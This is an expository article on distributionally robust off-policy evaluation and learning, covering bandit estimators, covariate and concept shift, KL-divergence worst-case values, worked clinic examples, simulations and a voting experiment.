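# Distributionally robust off-policy evaluation and learning under unknown covariate and concept shift

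## Learning a policy from logged decisions, and how the environment can change

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions that another rule made. Off-policy learning uses such records to choose a good rule. Both are useful where experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous. For example, a hospital might use years of treatment records to estimate whether a different way of treating patients would do better, or a website might use logs of the advertisements it showed to evaluate a different way of picking them. Standard methods assume that the new rule will operate in the environment that produced the records, with the same mix of people responding in the same way.

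Distributionally robust methods do not make that assumption. The analyst chooses a set of environments close to the one that produced the data and calculates a rule's worst performance across them. These methods reuse most of the techniques for the ordinary problem, so that problem comes first.

### The records and what they leave out

The data are $n$ independent records, each with a context $X$ (what the decision-maker knew about the case beforehand), an action $A$, and a reward $Y$ (higher is better). A policy $\pi$ maps a context to an action, or to a probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ for each action. The logging policy $\pi_0$ chose the recorded actions, and the probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ that it takes action $a$ in context $x$ is the propensity. Computer scientists call this set-up a contextual bandit.

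The difficulty is that a record holds the reward of one action only. In health care, as Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out, we find out how patients fared under the treatment they received and learn nothing about the alternatives. Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Every case has a reward $Y(a)$ for each possible action $a$, and the record reveals $Y = Y(A)$. The environment, written $P_0$, is the joint distribution of the context and all the potential outcomes. The value of a policy is the mean reward it would earn there:

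$$V(\pi) = E_{P_0}[Y(\pi(X))] = E_{P_0}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,\mu(X,a)\Big], \qquad \mu(x,a) = E_{P_0}[Y(a)\mid X=x].$$

In an invented clinic, group A makes up 80% of patients and group B the other 20%. Without treatment, patients in both groups recover with probability 0.5. Treatment raises this probability to 0.7 for group A and lowers it to 0.2 for group B. If recovery counts as a reward of 1, the expected reward is $0.8\times0.7 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.60$ for treating everyone, 0.50 for treating no one, and 0.66 for treating only group A.

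Suppose the clinic's doctors have treated half of the A patients and a fifth of the B patients. The recovery rate among the treated patients is about 0.65. This overestimates the recovery rate under a policy of treating everyone, because the doctors did not treat most of the B patients, whom the treatment harms.

Correcting for this takes two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same context, the choice of action is independent of the potential outcomes, $(Y(a))_a \perp A \mid X$. It fails if the doctors picked out the fitter patients within each group by a judgement that nobody recorded. When it holds, the mean recorded reward among cases with context $x$ and action $a$ equals $\mu(x,a)$. Overlap means that every relevant action has a propensity above zero, and most of the theory needs a fixed lower bound on that propensity. Agarwal and Kakade (2019) explain in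 their lecture notes, *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, that without overlap, every estimate has an unavoidable bias of order $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of contexts on which the new policy and the logging policy systematically disagree. Most authors also assume that rewards are bounded, mainly to shorten the proofs.

Evaluation estimates $V(\pi)$ for a given policy $\pi$. Learning searches a set of candidate policies $\Pi$, called the policy class, for a policy $\hat\pi$ with small regret, $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi)$. Learning is harder because the search favors policies whose value the estimator overestimates.

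### Four estimators

The direct method fits a model $\hat\mu(x,a)$ of the mean reward and averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat\mu(X_i,a).$$

A wrong model gives a wrong estimate, and more data may not help. For example, a linear model fitted to a curved relationship stays biased no matter how many decisions are logged.

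Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) leaves rewards unmodelled and reweights the recorded ones. Each record gets the weight $w_i = \pi(A_i\mid X_i)/\hat\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)$, where $\hat\pi_0$ is the known or estimated propensity:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i Y_i.$$

In the clinic, each treated A patient counts as two patients and each treated B patient as five. The average is $0.8\times0.5\times2\times0.7 + 0.2\times0.2\times5\times0.2 = 0.60$, which is correct. But the estimate is noisy because its variance grows with the square of the weights in Agarwal and Kakade's formula, so a few rare actions can dominate it.

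IPS can also produce nonsense in small samples. Take ten patients, of whom the doctors treated four from group A and one from group B, and suppose all five recovered. The weights sum to 13, and the estimated recovery rate under universal treatment is 130%. Self-normalised inverse propensity scoring (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

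The result is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it always lies within their range. It has a small bias, which vanishes as the sample grows.

Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, showed why this matters most for learning. In their example, restated in terms of rewards, there are $k$ contexts and $k$ actions, the logging policy picks actions uniformly at random, and the reward is 2 for the action that matches the context and 1 otherwise. No policy has an expected reward above 2. But if every context in the log is distinct, some policy reproduces every logged action, so each of its weights is $k$ and its IPS estimate is at least $k$. A learner that maximises the IPS estimate will pick that policy over the best one. They called this problem propensity overfitting. With self-normalisation, the estimate cannot exceed 2.

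SNIPS is no longer the best simple way to reduce variance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared it with an estimator that subtracts a constant $\beta$ from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards, $\beta + \frac1n\sum_i w_i(Y_i-\beta)$. They proved that in large samples SNIPS behaves like this estimator with $\beta$ set to the policy value, whereas the choice that minimises variance is $\mathrm{Cov}(w,wY)/\mathrm{Var}(w)$. For the policy of treating everyone in the clinic, these two values of $\beta$ are 0.60 and 0.45, and using the second reduces the variance by only about 5%. Jeunen and Gupta still regard SNIPS as a convenient default for very small samples. SNIPS also remains relevant here because the first distributionally robust estimators use its weights.

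The doubly robust estimator takes the subtraction further. In place of one constant it subtracts the reward model's prediction for each case:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\hat\mu(X_i,a) + w_i\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the direct method. The second uses the recorded rewards to correct the model's mistakes.

### Why the errors multiply

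Dudík and colleagues derived the bias of this estimator in a few lines. Hold both fitted models fixed, as if they came from separate data. Write $\Delta(x,a) = \hat\mu(x,a)-\mu(x,a)$ for the error of the reward model and $\rho(x,a) = \pi_0(a\mid x)/\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)$ for the ratio of true to estimated propensity, which is 1 when the propensity model is right. For a case with context $x$, the first term of the estimator equals $\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)(\mu+\Delta)$. In the correction term, the logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the weight divides by $\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)$, and the mean residual is $-\Delta$, which gives $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\rho\,\Delta$. Adding the two and averaging over contexts leaves

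$$E[\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}]-V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,\big(1-\rho(X,a)\big)\,\Delta(X,a)\Big].$$

The bias is zero if either factor is zero everywhere. By the same algebra, the direct method's bias is the average of $\Delta$ alone, and the IPS bias is the average of $(\rho-1)\mu$.

Suppose both of the clinic analyst's models are slightly wrong about group B. The reward model estimates the group's recovery rate under treatment at 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the propensity model estimates the group's chance of treatment at 0.25 instead of 0.20. The true value of treating everyone is 0.600.

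| Estimator | Large-sample estimate with both models off | Variance times $n$ with both models right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.620 | 0.04 |
| IPS | 0.592 | 0.96 |
| SNIPS | 0.617 | 0.67 |
| Doubly robust | 0.604 | 0.54 |

The direct method's tiny variance makes it look more precise than it is, because the figure excludes the noise from fitting the reward model. With 1,000 records, the standard error is about 0.031 for IPS and 0.023 for the doubly robust estimator.

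Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. They turned each dataset into a decision problem by picking one label at random for each example and revealing only whether that label was correct. Because they had the full labels, they knew the true value of every policy. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method, with a linear reward model, had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error than IPS. Policies learned from doubly robust estimates were also better than those learned from IPS on all the datasets. However, the experimenters knew the propensities exactly, so these results are evidence about variance but do not test the case of unknown propensities, which only the theory covers.

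### Cross-fitting and the policy class

The bias formula holds only if the fitted models are independent of the records they help to evaluate. A flexible reward model trained on a patient's outcome will partly overfit to it, making the residual $Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)$ too small for the correction term to work. Cross-fitting restores the independence. The analyst splits the records into $K$ folds and, for each fold, fits the reward and propensity models on the other $K-1$. Each record's predictions then come from models fitted without it, and the final estimate still averages over all $n$ records.

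*Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (Zhou, Athey and Wager, 2018) uses this device to show how much the product structure helps learning. The result requires the product of the two models' mean squared errors to shrink faster than $1/n$. It is enough for each root-mean-square error to fall slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Flexible machine-learning methods can often reach this slow rate, at which halving the error takes sixteen times the data. The regret of the learned policy then falls at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, at which halving it takes four times the data, and no method can improve on that rate in general. A learner that plugs propensities estimated at the $n^{-1/4}$ rate into IPS has a regret guarantee of only order $n^{-1/4}$. The difference matters when a context has dozens of variables and the logging policy was the unwritten habit of many doctors. It hardly matters in a clinic with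 two groups, where counting is enough to estimate everything well.

Regret also depends on the policy class. Zhou and colleagues note that the class may have to be restricted to policies that respect fairness rules or a budget, or that are simple enough for staff to apply and auditors to check, such as shallow decision trees. Restriction also helps statistically. For a finite class of $N$ policies, Agarwal and Kakade bound the regret of IPS learning, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, by $w_{\max}\sqrt{(2/n)\log(2N/\varepsilon)}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. A smaller class therefore lowers the bound, though the bound depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. However, the learner can't choose a better policy outside the class. If a rule forbids the clinic to treat by group, the clinic can only treat everyone or no one, and can't use the policy worth 0.66.

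### Two ways for the environment to change

The probability of a record $(x,a,y)$ factors into three parts:

$$P_0(x)\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\;P_0(y\mid x,a).$$

The middle factor belongs to the decision-maker. The first and last, the distribution of contexts and the distribution of outcomes given context and action, belong to the environment. Now let a policy $\pi$ run in a new environment $P_1$. The density ratio, which measures how much more likely a record is there than in the log, factors in the same way:

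$$\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P_1(y\mid x,a)}{P_0(y\mid x,a)}.$$

The IPS weight is the middle ratio. Ordinary off-policy methods correct for the change of policy and set the other two ratios to 1.

Covariate shift is a change in the first factor alone, so the mix of cases differs but a case of a given kind responds as before. Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in the last factor, so the same kind of case responds differently to the same action. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a firm that takes its American product recommendations to a new market. The new population may contain fewer highly educated customers, which is covariate shift. Young, educated customers store their data in the cloud in the United States but may prefer flash drives in a country with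 different privacy rules, which is concept shift.

Either kind of change can reverse a decision at the clinic. The clinic might open a branch where half of the patients belong to group B and nothing else differs. Or the mix might stay at 80 to 20 while the illness becomes resistant to the drug, so that treated A patients recover with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7.

| Environment | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Treat only group A |
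|---|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Covariate shift: half the patients in group B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Concept shift: treated A patients recover with 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

In both new environments, treating no one beats treating everyone, reversing the original ranking. Under covariate shift, the ranking changes at a B share of 40%.

The last column differs between the two cases. Treating only group A gives each patient the better option, and it remains the best policy under any covariate shift because changing the mix of patients doesn't change which option is better for each one. Covariate shift changes the best choice only when the policy class excludes the rule that is best for every context, as Blanchet and colleagues observe of decision trees and linear rules. Concept shift can make any policy stop being the best, including one that was best for every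 patient.

Covariate shift also does harm through estimation error. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of a subgroup that is rare in the old data, where a poor recommendation for it has little effect on the average outcome, but common in the new population. At the clinic, only 40 of every 1,000 records concern treated B patients. When we estimate the value of treating everyone, an error in these patients' estimated recovery rate is multiplied by 0.2 at the original clinic and by 0.5 at the branch.

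None of the four estimators detects this. Even with perfect models and unlimited records, the doubly robust estimator converges to 0.60 for universal treatment, while the branch that relies on it gets 0.45. The estimator is robust only to errors in the fitted models.

### What makes a shift unknown

An analyst can correct some shifts using data from the new environment. If the branch has already registered its patients, the analyst knows their groups and can estimate the first ratio and reweight the old records to match. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this setting, with full records from the source population and only contexts from the target. The analyst cannot correct concept shift from contexts alone, because they contain no information about how people will respond. Estimating the third ratio requires outcomes from the new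 environment.

Here, a shift is unknown when no sample from the new environment exists, as when a firm is about to enter a market or someone is choosing a policy for next year. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) notes that the usual correction for covariate shift needs contexts from the period in which the policy will run, which cannot be observed in advance.

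Researchers disagree about how much of this uncertainty to allow for. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, argue that contexts from the target environment are often available, so guarding against the worst possible mix of contexts is needlessly cautious. They would guard instead against changes in outcomes, which cannot be corrected for. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) provides some evidence that such changes are much of the problem. It used two large replication projects, in which different teams repeated the same studies on different populations, and found that differences in observed covariates accounted for only a limited part of the differences in results. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, instead treat both shifts as unknown, which suits a decision-maker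 who must commit to a policy before seeing any cases from the target environment.

That decision-maker cannot tell from the records which row of the clinic's table will apply, but can use them to estimate the lowest value a policy takes among all environments within some distance of the original one.

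## The worst-case value of a policy over nearby environments

To search for the worst environment near the original one, the analyst needs a measure of the distance between environments. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning in Offline Contextual Bandits*, used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is a new joint distribution of the context and the potential outcomes, its divergence from the training environment $P_0$ is the mean log density ratio, taken under $P$:

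$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=E_P\Big[\log\frac{dP}{dP_0}\Big].$$

It is zero when the two environments are identical, and it grows as $P$ puts more probability on cases that are rare under $P_0$. The uncertainty set $\mathcal U(\delta)$ contains every environment whose divergence is at most the radius $\delta$. Researchers often call this set a KL ball. The worst-case value of a policy is its lowest value in the ball:

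$$V_\delta(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U(\delta)}E_P[Y(\pi(X))].$$

If a policy has a worst-case value of 0.4, its average reward is at least 0.4 in every environment in the ball.

The divergence of a joint distribution splits into a part for contexts and a part for outcomes:

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=D(P_X\,\|\,P_{0,X})+E_{P_X}\big[D(P_{Y\mid X}\,\|\,P_{0,Y\mid X})\big].$$

The radius limits only the sum, so the ball allows covariate shift, concept shift or any mixture of them. The clinic's branch, where half the patients are in group B, has a divergence of $0.5\log(0.5/0.8)+0.5\log(0.5/0.2)\approx0.22$ from the original clinic. The environment with the resistant illness has a divergence of about 0.15. Both environments are inside a ball of radius 0.25 but outside a ball of radius 0.1.

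### From all environments to one number

The worst-case value is a minimum over infinitely many distributions, none of which the analyst has data from. Hu and Hong showed how to replace this minimization with a search over a single number in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2013). We write $R=Y(\pi(X))$ for the reward that the policy earns.

A change of measure expresses every environment $P$ in the ball as a reweighting of $P_0$ by the density ratio $L=dP/dP_0$, which is non-negative and has mean 1 under $P_0$. The mean reward under $P$ is $E_{P_0}[LR]$, and the divergence of $P$ from $P_0$ is $E_{P_0}[L\log L]$. The worst-case value is therefore the minimum of $E_{P_0}[LR]$ over non-negative $L$, subject to $E_{P_0}[L\log L]\le\delta$ and $E_{P_0}[L]=1$.

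Now replace the limit on divergence with a price $\alpha>0$ per unit of it, and minimise

$$E_{P_0}[LR]+\alpha\big(E_{P_0}[L\log L]-\delta\big)$$

over all $L$ with mean 1. Inside the ball the added term is zero or negative, so this minimum can't exceed the worst-case value. To find it, set the derivative with respect to $L$ to zero at each point. With $\nu$ as the multiplier for the condition that $L$ has mean 1, this gives $R+\alpha(\log L+1)+\nu=0$, so $L$ is proportional to $\exp(-R/\alpha)$:

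$$L_\alpha=\frac{\exp(-R/\alpha)}{E_{P_0}[\exp(-R/\alpha)]}.$$

Substituting $\log L_\alpha=-R/\alpha-\log E_{P_0}[\exp(-R/\alpha)]$ cancels the terms in $R$, and what remains is $-\alpha\log E_{P_0}[\exp(-R/\alpha)]-\alpha\delta$. Every positive $\alpha$ thus gives a lower bound on the worst-case value, and the best of these bounds is exact:

$$V_\delta(\pi)=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{-\alpha\log E_{P_0}\big[\exp(-R/\alpha)\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

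This is because the added term is zero at the $\alpha$ where the reweighted environment has a divergence of exactly $\delta$, so the bound equals the mean reward in an environment that belongs to the ball. No such $\alpha$ exists when the policy's lowest possible reward has a probability above $e^{-\delta}$ under $P_0$. The ball then contains an environment in which the policy always earns that lowest reward, and the formula approaches the same value as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

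The expectation in the formula is under $P_0$, the environment the records came from, so an analyst can estimate the worst-case value without data from a new environment.

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. With $\delta=0.1$, the best $\alpha$ is about 1.04, at which $E_{P_0}[\exp(-R/\alpha)]\approx0.506$. The worst-case value is $-1.04\log0.506-0.104\approx0.605$. A policy that always earns exactly 0.7 has a worst-case value of 0.7, because reweighting a constant doesn't change its mean. Robust learning therefore ranks this second policy higher, although ordinary learning ranks it lower because its mean reward is 0.7 rather than 0.8.

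The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the KL formula is closely related to a standard measure of risk, the entropic risk measure. The quantity $-\alpha\log E[\exp(-R/\alpha)]$ is the certain reward that a person with constant risk aversion $1/\alpha$ would accept in place of the gamble $R$. Caution about a changing environment is therefore mathematically the same as dislike of uncertain rewards within the original one. This can be a drawback because some of the variation in a patient's outcome is luck that would average out over many patients in any environment, yet the worst-case value still penalises it.

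### What the worst environment looks like

The density ratio $L_\alpha$ describes the worst environment. It gives more weight to low rewards and less to high ones, with a sharper contrast when $\alpha$ is small. In the longer version of the same work, Blanchet and colleagues call the resulting distribution exponentially tilted. They show that contexts where the policy tends to do badly become more common, and that within each context the outcomes of the policy's chosen action become worse. If the potential outcomes are independent given the context, the outcomes of the other actions keep their original distributions.

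For the policy of treating everyone at the clinic, with $\delta=0.1$, failures get a weight of 1.56 and recoveries a weight of 0.63. This changes the clinic as follows:

| | Original clinic | Worst environment for treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in group B | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Recovery of treated A patients | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Recovery of treated B patients | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Overall recovery rate | 0.60 | 0.38 |

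Most of the damage comes from concept shift. Of the total divergence of 0.100, the changed mix of patients accounts for only 0.016.

Each policy has its own worst environment. For the policy of treating no one, that environment lowers the recovery rates of untreated patients and leaves those of treated patients unchanged. Comparing two policies' worst-case values therefore means comparing the policies in different environments, and the one with the higher worst-case value may still perform worse in the environment where it is deployed.

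The worst case over the ball can also be much worse than the shift the analyst has in mind. To include the branch, the radius must be at least 0.22. At that radius, treating everyone has a worst-case value of 0.27, compared with 0.45 at the branch itself. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) argues more generally that distance-based sets are large and lead to overly conservative policies.

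### Small radii penalise variance

When $\delta$ is small the best $\alpha$ is large, and a series expansion gives $\log E[\exp(-R/\alpha)]\approx-E[R]/\alpha+\mathrm{Var}(R)/(2\alpha^2)$. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$E[R]-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{2\alpha}-\alpha\delta.$$

Its maximum is at $\alpha=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)/(2\delta)}$, which gives

$$V_\delta(\pi)\approx E[R]-\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

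The lemma on this limit in Si and colleagues omits the factor of 2 in $\alpha$. For the 0.8 success rate, the approximation gives 0.743 at $\delta=0.01$ (exact value 0.742) and 0.621 at $\delta=0.1$ (exact value 0.605).

The loss grows with the square root of the radius, so even a small ball reduces the value substantially. A radius of 0.01 lowers the 0.8 success rate by almost 0.06, and a radius of 0.1 lowers it by only about three times as much.

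### Other divergences, and CVaR

KL is one member of a family. For any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the $f$-divergence is $D_f(P\,\|\,P_0)=E_{P_0}[f(dP/dP_0)]$, and $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$ gives KL. Blanchet and colleagues extend their method to the Cressie-Read functions,

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},\qquad k>1,$$

which approach the KL function as $k$ approaches 1. The worst-case value again reduces to a search over one number, here written $\eta$:

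$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\big(1+k(k-1)\delta\big)^{1/k}\,E_{P_0}\big[(\eta-R)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Only rewards below $\eta$ enter the expectation.

For small radii, the choice of $f$ hardly matters. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) uses the fact that every smooth $f$ of this kind is approximately $f''(1)(t-1)^2/2$ near $t=1$. The worst-case value is then approximately $E[R]-\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)/f''(1)}$, and $f''(1)=1$ for KL and all Cressie-Read functions.

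The choice of divergence matters more when very bad outcomes are possible. Hu and Hong proved that if losses have such a heavy tail that $E[\exp(-R/\alpha)]$ is infinite for every $\alpha$, the worst-case value over a KL ball is $-\infty$ however small the radius. Over a Cressie-Read ball with $k=2$, the worst-case value is finite as long as the reward has finite variance, because this divergence penalises large density ratios more heavily. If rewards are bounded, the worst-case value is finite for both balls.

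Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the density ratio directly. Its set contains every environment in which no case is more than $1/\tau$ times as likely as before, for some fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The worst such environment puts all its probability on the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes, so the worst-case value is their mean reward. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) describes CVaR as a limiting case of divergence balls. For the policy with a success rate of 0.8, the worst half of outcomes consists of all the failures (0.2 of the total) and some of the successes (0.3 of the total), so the CVaR at $\tau=0.5$ is $0.3/0.5=0.6$. This is close to the KL result at $\delta=0.1$. But a KL ball must have a radius of at least $\log2\approx0.69$ to contain the whole CVaR set, and at that radius its worst-case value is only 0.25.

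CVaR is easier to explain to a decision-maker than a KL radius. A doctor can judge the statement "no kind of case becomes more than twice as common", but few people have an intuition for a divergence of 0.1.

### Estimating the worst-case value

Si and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the logging policy's propensities. The unknown part of the formula is $E_{P_0}[\exp(-R/\alpha)]$, the mean of a transformed reward, which importance weighting can estimate like any other mean. They use SNIPS, with the known propensities in the weights $w_i$:

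$$\hat V_\delta(\pi)=\max_{\alpha\ge0}\left\{-\alpha\log\frac{\sum_iw_i\exp(-Y_i/\alpha)}{\sum_iw_i}-\alpha\delta\right\}.$$

The function inside the braces is concave in $\alpha$, so Newton's method finds the maximum quickly. The weight has to stay outside the exponential. Faury and colleagues earlier proposed putting it inside, in effect using $\exp(-w_iY_i/\alpha)$, but Blanchet and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate doesn't converge to the worst-case value.

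For a fixed policy, they prove a central limit theorem. When the best $\alpha$ is above zero, the error multiplied by $\sqrt n$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2=\alpha^2\,E_{P_0}\left[\frac{(L_\alpha-1)^2}{\pi_0(\pi(X)\mid X)}\right].$$

As the radius shrinks, this becomes the variance of ordinary SNIPS. In the clinic example, the variance for treating everyone is 0.70 at $\delta=0.1$, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary value, so the worst case is barely harder to estimate than the mean. With 1,000 records, the worst-case estimate has a standard error of about 0.027.

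Dividing by the sum of the weights is essential here. Suppose the analyst divides by $n$ instead, as in plain IPS, and let $S=\frac1n\sum_iw_i$ be the mean weight. As $\alpha$ grows, every $\exp(-Y_i/\alpha)$ approaches 1, and the expression to maximise behaves like

$$-\alpha(\log S+\delta).$$

If the mean weight $S$ is below $e^{-\delta}$, the bracket is negative and the expression rises without limit, so the estimated worst-case value is infinite even though no reward exceeds 1. At $\delta=0.1$ the threshold is 0.905. The mean weight is 1 on average but varies from sample to sample. For the policy of treating everyone at the clinic, the probability that it falls below 0.905 is about 23% with 100 records and just under 1% with 1,000, using a normal approximation. Even when the estimate is finite, it is noisy, with a large-sample variance of 3.2 instead of 0.70.

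Learning makes the failure much more likely, since the learner searches for the policy with the highest estimate. A record has zero weight if the policy would not have taken its logged action, so it adds nothing to the average of $w_i\exp(-Y_i/\alpha)$ that the learner minimizes. The learner therefore favors policies that disagree with the log. Si and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where the learned policy matched as few logged actions as possible. This is the opposite of propensity overfitting, where the learner reproduces the logged actions.

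With normalised weights, the estimate is the exact worst-case value of a reweighted sample, so it stays within the range of the observed rewards, as ordinary SNIPS does. Overfitting is still possible. If a policy chooses the logged action on only three records and all three patients recovered, its estimated worst-case value is 1 at every radius.

### Learning a policy

The robust learner chooses the policy in the class $\Pi$ with the largest $\hat V_\delta(\pi)$. The algorithm alternates between two steps. With $\alpha$ fixed, it minimises the weighted average of $\exp(-Y_i/\alpha)$ over policies, which is an ordinary learning problem with a transformed reward. With the policy fixed, it updates $\alpha$ by a Newton step. If each step finds its optimum, the estimated value never falls, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum. Finding the best decision tree is generally intractable, so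 for trees Si and colleagues approximate the first step with a greedy search that picks the best first split, then repeats the search within each branch.

Blanchet and colleagues also work out what the learner would choose with unlimited data and no restriction on the policy class. In each context it takes the action with the smallest $E[\exp(-Y(a)/\alpha)\mid X=x]$, using one value of $\alpha$ for all contexts. If rewards are normal with mean $\mu(x,a)$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$, the rule is to choose the action with the largest

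$$\mu(x,a)-\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\alpha}.$$

Their main theorem shows that, with high probability, the worst-case-value regret is at most a constant times $\kappa/(b\eta\sqrt n)$, plus smaller terms that are also of order $1/\sqrt n$. The quantity $\kappa$ measures the complexity of the policy class and is at most $\sqrt{\log N}$ for $N$ policies, $\eta$ is the smallest propensity, and $b$ is a lower bound on the probability of every possible reward for every action in every context (or on its density, if rewards are continuous). The bound doesn't depend on $\delta$. They also prove that, with two actions and a radius of at most 0.226, no learner can do better than order $\kappa/\sqrt n$ on every problem.

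So robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, judged by the rate in $n$, but the constants make the guarantee useless at realistic sample sizes. For the clinic, with four deterministic policies and $\eta = b = 0.2$, the theorem for discrete rewards gives a bound of about $12{,}700/\sqrt n$ at 95% confidence. The theorem applies only when this bound is below 1, which takes roughly 160 million records.

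The assumption about $b$ is also stronger than overlap and bounded rewards, which are enough for ordinary learning. It rules out a treatment that always works in some group. Without it, the best known convergence rate for Cressie-Read sets in supervised learning gets slower as $k$ approaches 1, the KL case.

Worst-case-value regret compares the learned policy's lowest value across the environments with the highest such value that any policy in the class achieves. A more demanding definition would compare the learned policy, in each environment, with the best policy for that environment, and then take the largest gap. Blanchet and colleagues reject this definition because a single policy generally cannot be best in every environment, so the gap would stay above zero even with unlimited data.

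### Simulations

Si and colleagues first checked the estimator on simulated data with ten context variables, four actions and normally distributed rewards. They estimated the worst-case value of one fixed decision tree at $\delta=0.2$ in 100 repetitions. With 1,000 records, the standard error was 0.031 with unnormalised weights and 0.021 with normalised ones. With 100,000 records, these fell to 0.003 and 0.002, as the theory predicts. The tree's value was 0.25 with no shift, but its worst-case value was 0.02 at $\delta=0.2$ and about −0.17 at $\delta=0.8$.

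They then learned trees from 3,000 records at $\delta=0.1$ and tested them on new data where all potential outcomes were known.

| Learner | Value with no shift | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IPS | 0.243 | 0.059 |
| Robust, unnormalised weights | 0.240 | 0.067 |
| Robust, normalised weights | 0.243 | 0.075 |

Robustness did not reduce performance in the original environment. The best robust learner differs from IPS in also normalising its weights, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of robustness. When the experimenters let both kinds of learner see every potential outcome, which removes the need for weights, the worst-case values were 0.067 for the ordinary learner and 0.078 for the robust one. The difference of 0.011 is a cleaner estimate of the gain from robustness alone.

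Blanchet and colleagues ran a larger simulation with three actions and linear policies, repeated 1,000 times. The robust learner favored the action with the smallest variance, as the formula for normal rewards implies. With 500 records and $\delta=0.2$, its policies had a worst-case value of 0.100, compared with 0.085 for the ordinary learner and 0.062 for POEM, an earlier method by Swaminathan and Joachims. With 2,500 records the figures were 0.117, 0.114 and 0.106, so the robust learner's lead over the ordinary one shrank from 0.015 to less than 0.004. Protection against a changed environment should not disappear with more data, so much of the lead in small samples probably came from reduced overfitting. Blanchet and colleagues also suggest that the method may reduce overfitting, since it did better even in tests with very small shifts.

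All of these tests use shifts from the same family that the method guards against. They show that the algorithm finds policies with high worst-case values, but they can't show whether real environments change in this way.

### The voting experiment

Blanchet and colleagues ran a better test on real data from a field experiment by Gerber, Green and Larimer, which covered 180,002 voters in 101 cities during Michigan's August 2006 primary election. Each voter received no letter with probability 5/9, or one of four letters with probability 1/9 each. The mildest letter appealed to civic duty, and the strongest listed the voting records of the household and its neighbors, with a promise to publicise who voted this time. The context consisted of ten voter characteristics, such as year of birth and participation in earlier elections.

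If the reward were simply whether the person voted, the strongest letter would probably be best for nearly everyone. To make the choice harder, the experimenters subtracted an artificial penalty from each person's reward, rising from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the strongest letter. These penalties were close to the average turnout under each action, so every action had an average reward near zero.

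They left out one city at a time, learned a depth-3 decision tree from the other 100 and estimated its value in the omitted city by IPS. Cities differ in their mix of voters and probably also in how similar voters respond, so this tests both kinds of shift. Si, Blanchet and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, a conference talk, give the results for each radius:

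| Learner | Mean over cities | Standard deviation | Lowest city | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.039 | 0.099 | −0.284 | −0.110 |
| Robust, $\delta=0.1$ | 0.046 | 0.099 | −0.232 | −0.101 |
| Robust, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.037 | 0.090 | −0.231 | −0.079 |
| Robust, $\delta=0.3$ | 0.040 | 0.086 | −0.231 | −0.068 |
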